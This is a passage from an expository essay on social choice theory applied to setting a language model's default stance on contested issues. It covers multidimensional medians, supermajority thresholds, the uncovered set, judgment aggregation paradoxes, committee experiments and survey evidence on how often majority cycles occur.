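No two of the three people would both be closer to another proposal than to (2, 0). The city-block distance from A to C is 5, and (2, 0) is on one of the shortest routes between them, 2 from A and 3 from C. A position closer to both would give a route shorter than 5, which is impossible. The same argument applies to A and B, and to B and C. It works for any three people and any number of issues, because the median of three opinions on an issue is always between any two of them.

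With more people, the number of issues matters. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor claimed in 1971 that under city-block distance an odd number of voters always has an unbeaten position, however many issues there are. *More on Decision Rules and Policy Outcomes* (Kats and Nitzan, 1977) showed that the proof works for one or two issues but the claim is false for three or more. Humphreys and Laver give a counterexample with five people. Three are at (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the other two are at (−1, −1, −1). The issue-by-issue median is (0, 0, 0), but the first three people are 2 away from it and only 1 away from (1, 1, 1), so they outvote the other two to choose (1, 1, 1) over the median.

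Humphreys and Laver also simulated groups whose opinions on different issues were independent and normally distributed. With three issues, an unbeaten position existed in 66% of groups of five and 25% of groups of fifteen. With four issues, these figures fell to 31% and 1%. Strong correlation between issues helped a little, raising the chance from practically zero to 6% with six issues and fifteen people.

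The result also requires everyone to give the issues the same relative weight. If A cares twice as much about tax as about immigration, and C the reverse, both again prefer (1.5, 0.5) to (2, 0). For three people with random positions and random weights on two issues, the chance that an unbeaten position exists is one in nine.

Humphreys and Laver call it an open question whether people use city-block distance. Cognitive scientists have found that it fits judgments of similarity well when people perceive the features of an object separately. Humphreys and Laver also cite a few studies in which it predicted attitudes better than straight-line distance did, including one of how Norwegian voters rated parties and one of how Americans rated presidential candidates.

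An approximate fit to city-block distance might be enough. In their simulations with three people, the share of positions that beat the issue-by-issue median shrank towards zero as the distance measure approached city-block. But the few positions that still beat the median need not be close to it. Suppose two people are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under any measure between city-block and straight-line distance, however close to city-block, both prefer every point on the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0).

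City-block distance also requires a choice of issues and, unlike straight-line distance, it depends on the axes. If A, B and C added up their differences on x + y and y − x, the unbeaten position would be (2, 2). The argument for (2, 0) therefore assumes that people think about tax and immigration as two separate questions, and that a designer knows this.

The choice of distance measure can even reverse a unanimous preference. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider three people who each want to spend an entire budget on a different programme, so their ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The issue-by-issue median is (0, 0, 0), which spends nothing. By straight-line distance, all three people prefer an equal split between the programmes to spending nothing. By city-block distance, all three prefer spending nothing, because it is 1 away from each ideal point and the equal split is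 4/3 away.

A company may also have only a few written policies to choose from, and the issue-by-issue median may not be one of them. Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel (2024), in *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces*, discuss elections with a limited list of options, which can lack a Condorcet winner under city-block distance even with two issues. Here is an example with A, B and C:

| Option | City-block distance from A | From B | From C |
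|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A and C prefer (1, 1) to (3, 0), A and B prefer (3, 0) to (3, 2), and B and C prefer (3, 2) to (1, 1). Lassota and colleagues prove that with two issues, there is always a shortlist of at most four options such that every option left off it loses a majority vote to one on it. The shortlist consists of the option nearest to the issue-by-issue median in each of the four quarters of the plane around that median. This could help a company whose model presents several positions, but it doesn't identify a single default.

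### Requiring more than a bare majority

Another approach keeps the idea of an unbeaten position but makes positions harder to beat. Miller sets out a theorem that Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979. With m issues, an unbeaten position always exists if a rival needs the votes of more than m/(m + 1) of the people to win. If a rival can win with that share or less, there may be no unbeaten position.

For straight-line distance, Tukey depth shows why. Some position always has a depth of at least n/(m + 1). In a vote against any rival, at least that many people are level with this position or on the side away from the rival, and they all vote for it. The rival can therefore get at most m/(m + 1) of the votes.

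The threshold is half for one issue, two-thirds for two, three-quarters for three and 91% for ten. If each of the 107 issues in the Swedish election study were a separate dimension, the threshold would be over 99%, and a position would count as "unbeaten" unless an alternative had almost unanimous support.

Greenberg's threshold is for the worst case, and a much lower threshold is enough for typical populations. Miller reports two computer-generated sets of 435 ideal points, one without clusters and one with two polarised clusters of almost equal size. In both, an unbeaten position existed when a rival needed 230 votes (53%) to beat it.

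Caplin and Nalebuff found a threshold that doesn't rise with the number of issues. They proved that, under certain conditions on how opinions are distributed, no alternative can beat the mean if it needs 64% of the vote (the exact figure is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%). Gershkov and colleagues describe the main conditions as a large number of voters and a log-concave distribution, although the theorem also covers some more general distributions.

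In a log-concave distribution, opinion can't thin out between two groups and then become denser again. If one position has four times the density of another, the density halfway between them must be at least twice that of the sparser one. The normal distribution, an even spread over a square or a disc, and the exponential distribution all qualify. The exponential distribution shows why the threshold can't be any lower, because about 63.2% of people are below its mean and all of them prefer a slightly lower position to the mean itself.

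Polarised populations don't meet the condition. If 70% of people want a top tax rate of 10% and 30% want 80%, the mean is 31%, and the 70% would vote to replace it with 10%. If A, B and C stand for three equal-sized camps, their mean, (2, 1), loses a vote to (2, 0) by 67% to 33%.

If opinion does meet the condition and a company makes the mean its model's default stance, the company can tell any critic that fewer than 64% of people prefer the critic's alternative. This reply is much weaker than the one Black's theorem would allow, because 63% of people might prefer the alternative, but it does rule out the complaint that an overwhelming majority prefers it.

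A company could give the same reply for many other defaults. In the earlier example, five people wanted top tax rates of 10%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 70%. Three votes are only 60%, so a rival needs four, and every rate from 25% to 40% is unbeaten. With the three camps, if a rival needs more than two-thirds of the vote, every point in the triangle is unbeaten, including each camp's ideal point. A company could therefore adopt all of camp A's views and truthfully say that no alternative has the required support.

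A supermajority rule also favours whatever is already in place. In a legislature, that is existing law. A new model has no existing default, so the rule would protect the first default only because the company chose it.

### The uncovered set

A designer could instead rule out bad positions without singling out one as the centre. One position covers another if it beats that position and also beats everything that position beats. There is little reason to choose a covered position, since the one that covers it does at least as well against every rival. The positions that remain form the uncovered set. Each member beats every other position either directly or by beating a third position that beats it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member.

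The uncovered set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre because a position beats any other that is more than two radii further from the centre. A position more than four radii out loses to the centre and to everything within two radii of it. It can only beat positions more than two radii out, and the centre beats all of those too. The centre therefore covers any position beyond four radii, which excludes that position from the set.

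Miller's computer calculations suggest that the set is usually smaller than this, with a boundary about 2 to 2.5 radii from the centre. The set also never includes a position if there is another that everyone prefers. For A, B and C, four radii is about 4.28, enough to cover the whole triangle, so only this unanimity condition keeps the set inside it.

All the single points in the table of centres are uncovered, so the uncovered set can't settle the choice between them. For instance, (2, 0) beats (2, 2) with the votes of A and B but does not cover it, because (2, 2) beats (1, 1) with the votes of B and C, and (1, 1) beats (2, 0) with the votes of A and C.

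The uncovered set is more useful when the yolk is small. Polarisation can make the yolk large and also push it to one side. In Miller's example, one cluster has 218 people and the other has 217, and the yolk is next to the inner edge of the larger cluster, not midway between the two. If one person moved from the larger cluster to the smaller, the yolk would jump to the other side, and so would the circle that limits the uncovered set.

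### What people can gain by misstating their views

A company that calculates a centre from survey answers must consider whether people will answer honestly, especially if activists or parties know how it will use the results. On a single issue, nobody can move the median closer to their own position by lying. The substitutes vary considerably in how well they protect against such manipulation.

The mean offers no protection against misreporting. If C claims to want (2, 9) instead of (2, 3), the mean moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3), where C wants it. In general, one person who knows everyone else's answers can put the mean anywhere if the survey doesn't limit the answers. The halfspace median has the same weakness in this example if the company chooses the triangle's centre of gravity as its single point, because that point is also the mean.

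The geometric median is much harder to move. El-Mhamdi and colleagues restate a result that no minority, even a coordinated one, can move it wherever they like. C gains nothing by lying about the position (2, 3). A can gain by claiming to want (0, −0.13), but this brings the result only about 0.1% closer to A's real ideal point.

In other groups, a person can gain more by lying. In one three-person example, honesty leaves a person nearly 15% further from the result than the best lie would. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit across all possible groups, though very large gains require the person's ideal point to be in a very particular place. They also show that in large populations with at least five issues and smoothly distributed opinion, the possible gain has a limit, which is higher when opinion is more stretched along one direction.

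Political opinion may be polarised along one line, in which case someone who lies to shift the centre usually does best by reporting a position closer to that line. If many people do this, the reported opinions look even more polarised, which increases the incentive to lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that people could end up ignoring every issue except the most divisive one. They propose weakening people's pull on the centre along polarised directions, but leave open how to find the right adjustment in general.

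With the issue-by-issue median, as with the median in one dimension, no individual can gain by lying, provided the issues are fixed and people care about straight-line distance. Gershkov and colleagues report that, with two issues and an odd number of people, issue-by-issue medians are the only rules that prevent anyone from gaining by lying, treat everyone equally, and never choose a position when another would suit someone better and nobody worse. These rules differ only in which pair of axes they use. A company that wants all three properties must therefore choose which issues to use as axes, and the example shows that this choice can move the result much further than A's best lie moves the geometric median.

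The protection doesn't extend to groups. If A and C both claim to want (1.5, 0.5), that becomes the issue-by-issue median, and both of them prefer it to (2, 0). With three or more issues, there may be no rule with all three properties. Under the issue-by-issue median, none of the three people with different spending priorities has a reason to lie alone, but they get a budget of nothing, which all of them like less than an equal split if they judge by straight-line distance.

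## Majority answers that contradict one another

Majority answers can contradict one another even when nobody measures the distance between positions. Suppose that people answer yes or no to a list of questions, and a designer gives the model the majority answer to each. Dana, Eli and Fay are judging three propositions about a budget: the government should cut taxes, it should raise spending, and it should not enlarge the deficit. Dana accepts both the tax cut and the extra spending, and is happy to borrow for them. Eli would pay for a tax cut by spending less. Fay would pay for higher spending with higher taxes.

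| | Cut taxes | Raise spending | Do not enlarge the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | no |
| Eli | yes | no | yes |
| Fay | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each proposition wins by two votes to one. But a government can't do all three unless it has another source of money, and nobody in the group accepts all three. A model that used these majority answers as its defaults would recommend an impossible budget, although Dana, Eli and Fay are each consistent.

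Two majority answers can't contradict each other, because any two majorities in the same group share at least one member, who accepts both propositions without contradiction. A contradiction requires three or more propositions that conflict only when taken all together. A set of questions that contains no such combination has what logicians call the median property, which *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) describes as the condition that makes majority rule safe. Endriss (2016) points out in *Judgment Aggregation* that questions with no logical links between them always have this property. Rankings lack it because "X is better than Y", "Y is better than Z" and "Z is better than X" conflict only when taken together, so a majority cycle is one case of the same problem.

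### List and Pettit's theorem

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that replacing majority rule with something similar won't solve it. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people and any list of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". No rule for turning individual answers into group answers can meet all of these conditions:

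- It works for every combination of individual views, as long as each person's own view is complete and consistent and includes whatever follows from it (universal domain).
- It counts everyone equally (anonymity).
- It treats all propositions alike, so the group's answer on each depends only on who accepts that proposition, and the same pattern of support always gives the same answer (systematicity).
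- The group accepts each proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from its other answers.

The budget example shows why. If a rule counts everyone equally and treats all propositions alike, only the number of people who accept a proposition can matter. If two out of three is enough, the group accepts all three budget propositions and contradicts itself. If two isn't enough, the group must accept the negation of any proposition that two people accept. That negation has one supporter, so one supporter must be enough for any proposition. Now suppose Dana, Eli and Fay each accept only one of the three propositions, and each a different one. Each proposition then has one supporter, so the group again accepts all three.

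The theorem shows that no such rule can always avoid contradictions, but not that contradictions are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, that requires less of the rule. The group's answer to each question must depend only on people's answers to that question, and the group must accept anything that everyone accepts. If the propositions have enough links between them, the only rule that meets these conditions and always gives complete and consistent answers is to copy one person.

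### What each escape gives up

A group can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion. In Kornhauser and Sager's example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the contract, and another only the breach. Each premise has a majority, so the court finds the defendant liable, even though two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable. This procedure gives up systematicity, because it counts votes on the premises but not on liability.

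A group that votes on the premises first can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by two votes to one and the group gives up the pay rise, although all three workers oppose doing so.

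The group must also agree on which questions are the premises. If Dana, Eli and Fay settle taxes and spending first, the deficit has to grow, and the group ends up with Dana's view. Starting with taxes and the deficit leads to Eli's view, and starting with spending and the deficit leads to Fay's.

A group that decides the conclusion first must still deal with the premises. The court could acquit and leave them undecided, which gives up completeness. Or it could reverse its finding on one of them to fit the verdict, which gives up systematicity. It would then have to tell the losing side that there was no contract or no breach, although a majority had found that each existed.

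A group that suspends judgment on some propositions gives up completeness. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k propositions will never contradict itself if it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any accepted proposition, so at least one person accepts them all, and because that person's views are consistent, the group's are too. With three propositions, the threshold is two-thirds, and none of the budget propositions has more support than that. With 20, it is 95%, and a model that followed this rule would have few opinions on anything controversial.

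The remaining option is to choose the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements, on average, with people's own views. Nehring and Pivato (2018) study this rule in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*. It is the closest counterpart to the median on a line, which minimises total distance. For Dana, Eli and Fay, it produces a three-way tie between their own views.

Suppose instead that Dana, Eli and Fay represent camps of 40%, 35% and 25%. Dana's view now wins, with an average of 1.2 disagreements per person, against 1.3 for Eli's. The group therefore accepts a larger deficit, although 60% of people oppose one. This gives up systematicity, because the group's answer on the deficit depends on the votes about taxes and spending. The winning view also depends on which questions the survey asks. If the survey adds a question that everybody answers the same way they answered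 the one about the deficit, Eli's view wins, with an average of 1.7 disagreements against 1.8 for Dana's.

A group could also give up anonymity and let one person decide. For a language model, that would mean adopting the views of whoever runs the company that develops it.

### Packages that nobody chose

The majority answers to a set of questions may match no single person's views, even when the questions are unrelated and the answers can't contradict each other. If the budget propositions were replaced with lowering the voting age, banning fireworks and building a new airport, and the pattern of votes stayed the same, all three would pass even though no voter wanted all three. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) used the name *The paradox of multiple elections* for cases in which the winning combination gets the fewest votes of any, or ties for the fewest.

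With four questions, the majority answers can be the opposite of the most popular combination. In an example from Brams and colleagues, eight of eleven voters say yes to three questions and no to one, with two of the eight opposing each question. The remaining three voters say no to everything. Yes wins every question by six votes to five, even though nobody voted yes on all four and the most popular combination is four noes.

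Brams and colleagues also examined about 1.8 million ballots that Los Angeles County voters cast on 28 propositions in 1990. Nobody voted for the winning combination, which is not very surprising because there are 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions. Three related propositions on environmental bonds are better evidence. Fewer than 6% of voters chose the winning combination of yes, no, yes, while 26% voted for all three bonds and 25% voted against all three.

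A combination that nobody ranks first might still be a good compromise. The Ostrogorski paradox shows that it might not be. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described it in 1976 and named it after Moise Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives an example with five voters:

| Issue | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Majority |
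|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Y | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Z | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

One party says yes on every issue, and its rival says no. If each person votes for the party they agree with on more issues, voters 3, 4 and 5 choose the second party, which wins by three votes to two even though it takes the minority position on each issue.

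No package is a Condorcet winner. Three people prefer yes on each issue, so any package that includes a no loses to the same package with that answer changed to yes. That leaves only the package of majority answers, three yeses, which loses to three noes.

A party probably rarely wins while taking the minority side on every issue if people give the issues equal weight. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* finds that the chance is always below 2% with three issues and a large electorate, and zero with two issues. But people may not give issues equal weight. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, reports American survey data on abortion, healthcare, immigration and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Among people who agreed with each party on two of the four, Donald Trump led Joe Biden by 49.4% to 27.5%. Some of that gap may reflect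 opinions of the candidates, or issues that the comparison left out.

### Principles, cases and rules without exceptions

Moral views are especially prone to contradictory majorities, because moral principles have consequences for particular cases. For example, three claims can't all be true: that it is wrong to cause serious suffering merely for enjoyment, that pig farming does so, and that pig farming is acceptable. A vegetarian might accept the first two. Someone who thinks farmed pigs suffer little could accept the first and third, and someone who thinks animal suffering matters less could accept the second and third. In a group of these three people, each claim has a majority. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* shows that any logic that extends classical logic in the standard way has the same problem, so adding words such as "ought" and "permissible" to the logic doesn't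 help.

A designer who collects people's reasons can get very different results from one who collects their verdicts. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) took 600 disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge whether somebody behaved badly. They used a language model to record whether each commenter saw harm, intent, empathy or an apology. Software then settled each point by a weighted vote and derived a verdict from fixed rules, such as that intentional harm always deserves blame. This verdict differed from the forum's own in 62% of cases.

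That figure doesn't measure how often majorities contradict themselves. The forum's verdict comes from the highest-scoring comment, not a count of opinions, and comments that the language model rated as well reasoned got more weight. The researchers also wrote the rules and selected highly controversial disputes.

Asking only about principles loses information too. Most people might endorse both honesty and kindness, but that doesn't settle whether to tell a dying man that his son is in prison. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes asking people which of two values is wiser in a particular context, because a vote on values in isolation wouldn't record that judgment.

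Majority answers on single issues are also a poor guide to which package people would accept when some of them treat a moral rule as non-negotiable. Drutman relates another of Rae and Daudt's examples, in which one-fifth of a population believes that euthanasia is always wrong, another fifth believes that eating meat is, and another fifth believes that fighting a war is. Each of these groups would permit the other two practices, and everyone else would permit all three, so each practice has 80% support. But if each group cares most about its own rule, the 60% who object to one of the practices prefer a package that forbids all three to one that permits them all. This happens only if the people with absolute rules together outnumber everyone else.

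### Which moral questions fit on a scale

The answers to some moral questions have a natural order. Suppose five people think abortion should be legal up to 0, 0, 12, 20 and 24 weeks. Asked whether it should be legal at 10, 16 and 22 weeks, the majority answers yes, no and no, as does the person whose limit is 12 weeks. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority answers can't contradict one another if people can be ordered so that, for every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority answers are those of the person in the middle. This result gives up universal domain, because it covers only populations that can be ordered this way. Dana, Eli and Fay can't be, because whoever is in the middle rejects a proposition that the other two accept.

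*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) finds that the median has an advantage in consistency. Rules with a cut-off other than one-half are generally consistent only if people also line up in the same direction on every proposition.

The median can lose even when every position lies on one scale, if some people hold an absolute rule. If the two people at 0 weeks regard every abortion as equally wrong, they may refuse to choose between limits of 12 and 20 weeks. The 20-week limit then beats the median of 12 weeks by two votes to one. Black's theorem requires each person's preferences to fall off steadily from their ideal point, and these two people's preferences don't, although their yes-or-no answers still fit on the same scale as everyone else's.

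The answers to other moral questions have no obvious order. A hospital with one kidney could give it to the patient who has waited longest, the one who would gain the most years of life, or the winner of a lottery. If each option is somebody's last choice, no arrangement on a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked, as in the example about sending troops to a war. This could plausibly happen in the dilemmas that *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes, where different moral perspectives support and oppose each option. A majority may still agree on one answer, but that isn't guaranteed.

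The answers to a moral question fit on a scale when the question is how much, how long or how many, and people object more the further an answer is from their own. They don't fit when the options express different principles, or when some people object equally to every departure from a rule.

### Answering each question separately

A designer might reply that a language model doesn't need a worldview. Many users ask about only one issue, and the model's answer to them still has majority support, whatever it tells another user about a different issue. Nobody has to put all the majority answers into practice together, as a government would. Ordinary people also get by with inconsistent views.

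This reply is good when the questions have no logical links. The answers then can't contradict each other, and the worst outcome is a combination of views that few people hold, which a user who asks only one question will never see. List and Pettit reject contradictory judgments mainly because they can't guide action, and a model that answers isolated questions isn't carrying out a plan.

Giving the majority answer to each question becomes a problem when a user asks linked questions in one conversation. Suppose a user deciding how to vote asks in turn whether the government should cut taxes, whether it should raise spending, and whether the deficit should grow. The model gives the majority answers, which are yes, yes and no. The user will probably then ask how the government can cut taxes and raise spending without increasing the deficit, and the model can't answer without withdrawing one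 of its earlier answers.

The model could instead make each answer fit its earlier ones. This guarantees consistency, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a sequential priority rule when the order is fixed in advance. In a conversation, though, the user chooses the order. Someone who asks about the deficit last hears that it should grow, while someone who asks about taxes last hears that they shouldn't fall. Users could reverse any one of the three answers by asking that question last. The company could prevent this by fixing the order, but for Dana, Eli and Fay that means choosing one person's complete view and giving it to everybody.

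A model that only reports opinion avoids the contradiction. It can truthfully tell the user that most of the group want lower taxes, most want higher spending, most want no increase in the deficit, and nobody wants all three. But if the user then asks which budget to support, the model can't get an answer from those reports.

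## Committee experiments and election records: how often majorities cycle

Theorems about majority rule describe which proposals could win, but not which ones people will make or when they will stop voting. A group without a Condorcet winner might move far from the centre, as McKelvey's theorem allows, or it might settle on a compromise. Political scientists have looked for cycles in laboratories, legislatures and election surveys, and have found far fewer than many of them expected.

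### Committees at a blackboard

Fiorina and Plott (1978) reported the best-known experiment in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*. Each of their 65 five-person committees had to choose a point on a blackboard grid by majority vote. The axes had no political labels (Palfrey 2005, *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*). Fiorina and Plott gave each member an ideal point and paid them more the closer the final choice was to it, so they knew everyone's preferences in advance.

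Each committee started from a point that paid everybody badly. Members raised their hands to propose other points, and a proposal that won a majority became the new starting point for discussion. Discussion ended only when a majority voted to adjourn, so a committee could keep returning to the same points until then.

Two of the arrangements of ideal points had a Condorcet winner. The researchers made a third by taking one of these and moving one member's ideal point a short distance, which left no unbeaten point. If committees behaved as chaotically as some readers of McKelvey expected, this small change should have scattered their choices over the whole board.

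Whether a Condorcet winner existed made little difference to what committees chose. When there was one, few committees chose it exactly, but most finished nearby, and it predicted the results better than any other theory compared. Without one, the choices clustered in much the same area and were only slightly more spread out.

We would expect this from the yolk, because a small departure from symmetry produces a small yolk. The experiment is therefore good evidence that nothing dramatic happens when the Condorcet winner disappears, but weaker evidence about populations far from symmetric, such as A, B and C with their views on tax and immigration.

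Choices also clustered less when members were paid less, and Fiorina and Plott concluded that experiments on unmotivated people may be a poor guide to politics. People who answer a survey about a chatbot's default stance usually have nothing at stake.

Palfrey reports that in other researchers' experiments, choices still clustered near the Condorcet winner when members could change only one axis at a time, and when committees had 23 to 45 people. But when Roger Kormendi and Charles Plott let one member block any proposal, the results fell along the line between the Condorcet winner and that member's ideal point. A company that decides which drafts of a default people may vote on has a similar power.

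Groups can also fail to choose a Condorcet winner even when one exists. McKelvey and Ordeshook describe vote-trading experiments in which committees chose the Condorcet winner less than half the time. They conclude that its existence isn't the only thing that determines what a committee does.

### The uncovered set or fairness

Fiorina and Plott suspected that some undiscovered theory would explain their results. Miller proposed the uncovered set two years later, but for a long time nobody could calculate it for most groups. Once computers were fast enough, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues reexamined the classic experiments in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used* (2006) and found that more than 90% of the choices were in the uncovered set. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) reports that 12 of the 15 choices in Fiorina and Plott's condition without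 a Condorcet winner were in the set.

A high share means little if the set is large, because a set that covered the whole board would contain every choice. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, by Sened, Miller and colleagues, reports new experiments that varied the set's size and location. Members of the five-person committees could send each other anonymous messages. The 35-person groups had little or no communication, and their ideal points formed two party-like clusters.

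| Group | Sessions | Choices inside the uncovered set | Inside or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 people, small uncovered set | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 people, first cluster larger | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 people, second cluster larger | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is less informative than it looks, because the uncovered set there made up about 64% of the Pareto set (the positions that aren't Pareto dominated). In the second row it made up 18%. Random choices from the Pareto set would have landed in the uncovered set about five times in 28, so the actual count of 17 is good evidence for the theory. Over all 103 sessions, 63% of the choices were inside the uncovered set and 76% were inside or very close.

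Of these groups, the 35-person ones most resemble a polarised electorate. Moving a few people from one cluster to the other shifted the uncovered set, and the groups' choices shifted with it. A group's choice therefore depended on which side had a slight majority. Sened and colleagues caution that choices within the set weren't necessarily stable, since a majority could still replace one with another.

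The clustering might instead occur because people like fair results. Central positions tend to be uncovered, but they also tend to pay everybody a similar amount. Palfrey describes an experiment in which Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller separated these two properties by giving committees a choice between an unbeaten option and a fair one. Eight of the ten committees chose the fair option.

Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, ran a similar test of the uncovered set. Five-person committees again chose points on a plane, but the experiment moved the points with equal payments while keeping the uncovered set the same. The set contained 94% of the committees' decisions when those points were inside it, but only 4% when they were outside. Sauermann concludes that concern for others is the real reason majority decisions are predictable.

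The position that treats A, B and C equally is about (2, 0.83), which is 2.17 from each of their ideal points. A and B could outvote C and move to (2, 0), which is 0.17 closer to each of their ideal points and 0.83 further from C's. People who cared only about their own distance would make that change, but the committees in these experiments might well have refused.

A shared sense of fairness could thus lead a group to a settled choice when its members' separate interests don't. Fairness would be harder to use in setting a language model's default stance, because people on opposite sides of the abortion debate have no common unit for comparing their losses, as committee members in the laboratory had with money. If they also disagree about what a fair compromise is, there may be no majority on fairness either.

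### Why legislatures seem stable

In a 1980 article, the political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorems that politics had no equilibria to predict, and he called it "the dismal science" for that reason. But legislatures don't usually reverse their decisions every week, and in 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so much stability.

Kenneth Shepsle had offered an answer in 1979: legislatures have rules that keep most alternatives off the agenda. Committees control which bills reach a vote, and some legislatures require amendments to be about the bill's subject. Such rules can split a choice about many issues into votes on one issue at a time, and Black's theorem may then apply to each vote. Under such a rule, A, B and C would stay at (2, 0).

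Riker objected that a majority can also decide the rules. A and C both prefer (1.5, 0.5) to (2, 0), so they have a reason to abolish the rule against changing both issues together. Rules can delay a conflict between majorities but can't eliminate it if the same people can rewrite them.

Users of a language model can't vote to change its developer's rules, so a company could keep a default in place for years by refusing to consider alternatives. The default's survival wouldn't be evidence that the public had settled on it.

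Israel is an example of how much rules can matter. Bianco and colleagues estimated the positions of its voters and parties on security and religion. After the 1992 election, the Labor Party's position was a Condorcet winner in parliament. Parliaments are more likely than electorates to have a Condorcet winner, because a party's members can vote as a bloc.

In 1996, Israelis began electing the prime minister on a separate ballot. Supporters of the reform hoped it would strengthen large, moderate parties, but many voters used their other ballot for smaller ones. Although voters' positions changed only slightly, the parliament's uncovered set grew considerably. The parliament later abandoned the reform.

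Bianco and colleagues also followed a 1974 bill on federal school funding and busing for racial integration through the US Senate. The original Democratic bill was liberal on both subjects, but a series of amendments moved it into the Senate's estimated uncovered set. The amendments didn't move the bill all over the plane, even though senators' views on the two subjects were only weakly related.

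### Riker's historical cycles and Mackie's reply

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that if a majority prefers something else whatever the outcome, the result depends on who controlled the agenda, and nobody can read it as the will of the people. He supported this with historical cases of alleged cycles, including some from the years before the American Civil War.

Gerry Mackie rechecked these cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that Riker had made false assumptions about what the people involved preferred. Such mistakes are easy to make because most voting records show only a first choice. Suppose that 40% of voters choose X, 35% choose Y and 25% choose Z. A historian has to guess how each group ranked the other two options:

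| Voters | Ranking in the first guess | Ranking in the second guess |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| 35% | Y, Z, X | Y, Z, X |
| 25% | Z, X, Y | Z, Y, X |

Under the first guess, X beats Y by 65% to 35%, Y beats Z by 75% to 25%, and Z beats X by 60% to 40%. Under the second, Y beats both rivals, so there is no cycle. Both guesses fit the same recorded votes and differ only in the second choice of a quarter of the voters.

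Mackie's corrections undermine Riker's evidence, but they don't prove that cycles never happen. In *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006), Gehrlein reviewed the existing studies and found that cycles weren't widespread, although some elections clearly had them. Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the evidence again, found only 47 studies covering 265 elections, and concluded that the importance of cycles was still unsettled.

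Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one of the clear cases of a majority cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. Because the poll asked for each comparison directly, this result doesn't depend on a historian's guesses about voters' second choices.

### Surveys of 253 elections

The largest study so far, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), uses surveys in which 424,413 people rated how much they liked each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates in 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections across 59 countries.

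They found a Condorcet winner in every parliamentary election and in 40 of the presidential ones. The exception was Peru's 2011 presidential election, which had a cycle. The cycle disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to groups that the survey had under-represented, and the former president Alejandro Toledo then beat every other candidate. Of the 8,099 possible sets of three options within the same election, only five (0.06%) had cycles.

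To check whether they had missed some cycles by chance, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 random samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the samples contained a cycle that left no winner. They also added random noise to people's ratings and got similar results.

The Dutch election of 2017 shows why cycles can be rare even when the votes are close. Among the survey's respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GreenLeft by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, since D66 also beat GreenLeft. Only respondents who ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last supported both reversals. Few left-wing voters prefer conservatives to centrists, and only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking.

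This is a looser version of Black's condition, under which nobody ranks the middle option last. Here, fewer than 20% of respondents did. Across the elections, Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale. Exceptions were common, but there were seldom enough of them to produce a cycle.

Opinions about parties weren't one-dimensional, however. Explaining the ratings took three underlying dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%. The theorems about two or more issues concern every possible position, while these voters were choosing among a few parties. One party could therefore be a Condorcet winner among those running even if there were no Condorcet winner among all possible positions.

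The data also have gaps. Barbaro and Kurella identify two national elections where earlier research found a likely cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016. Their own data begin in 1996, after the Danish election, and leave out most American presidential elections because the surveys asked about only two candidates. They also cite Desai and Kalandrakis's study of 196 parliamentary elections, which found an unbeaten party in every election but, in most of them, no party that strictly beat all the others.

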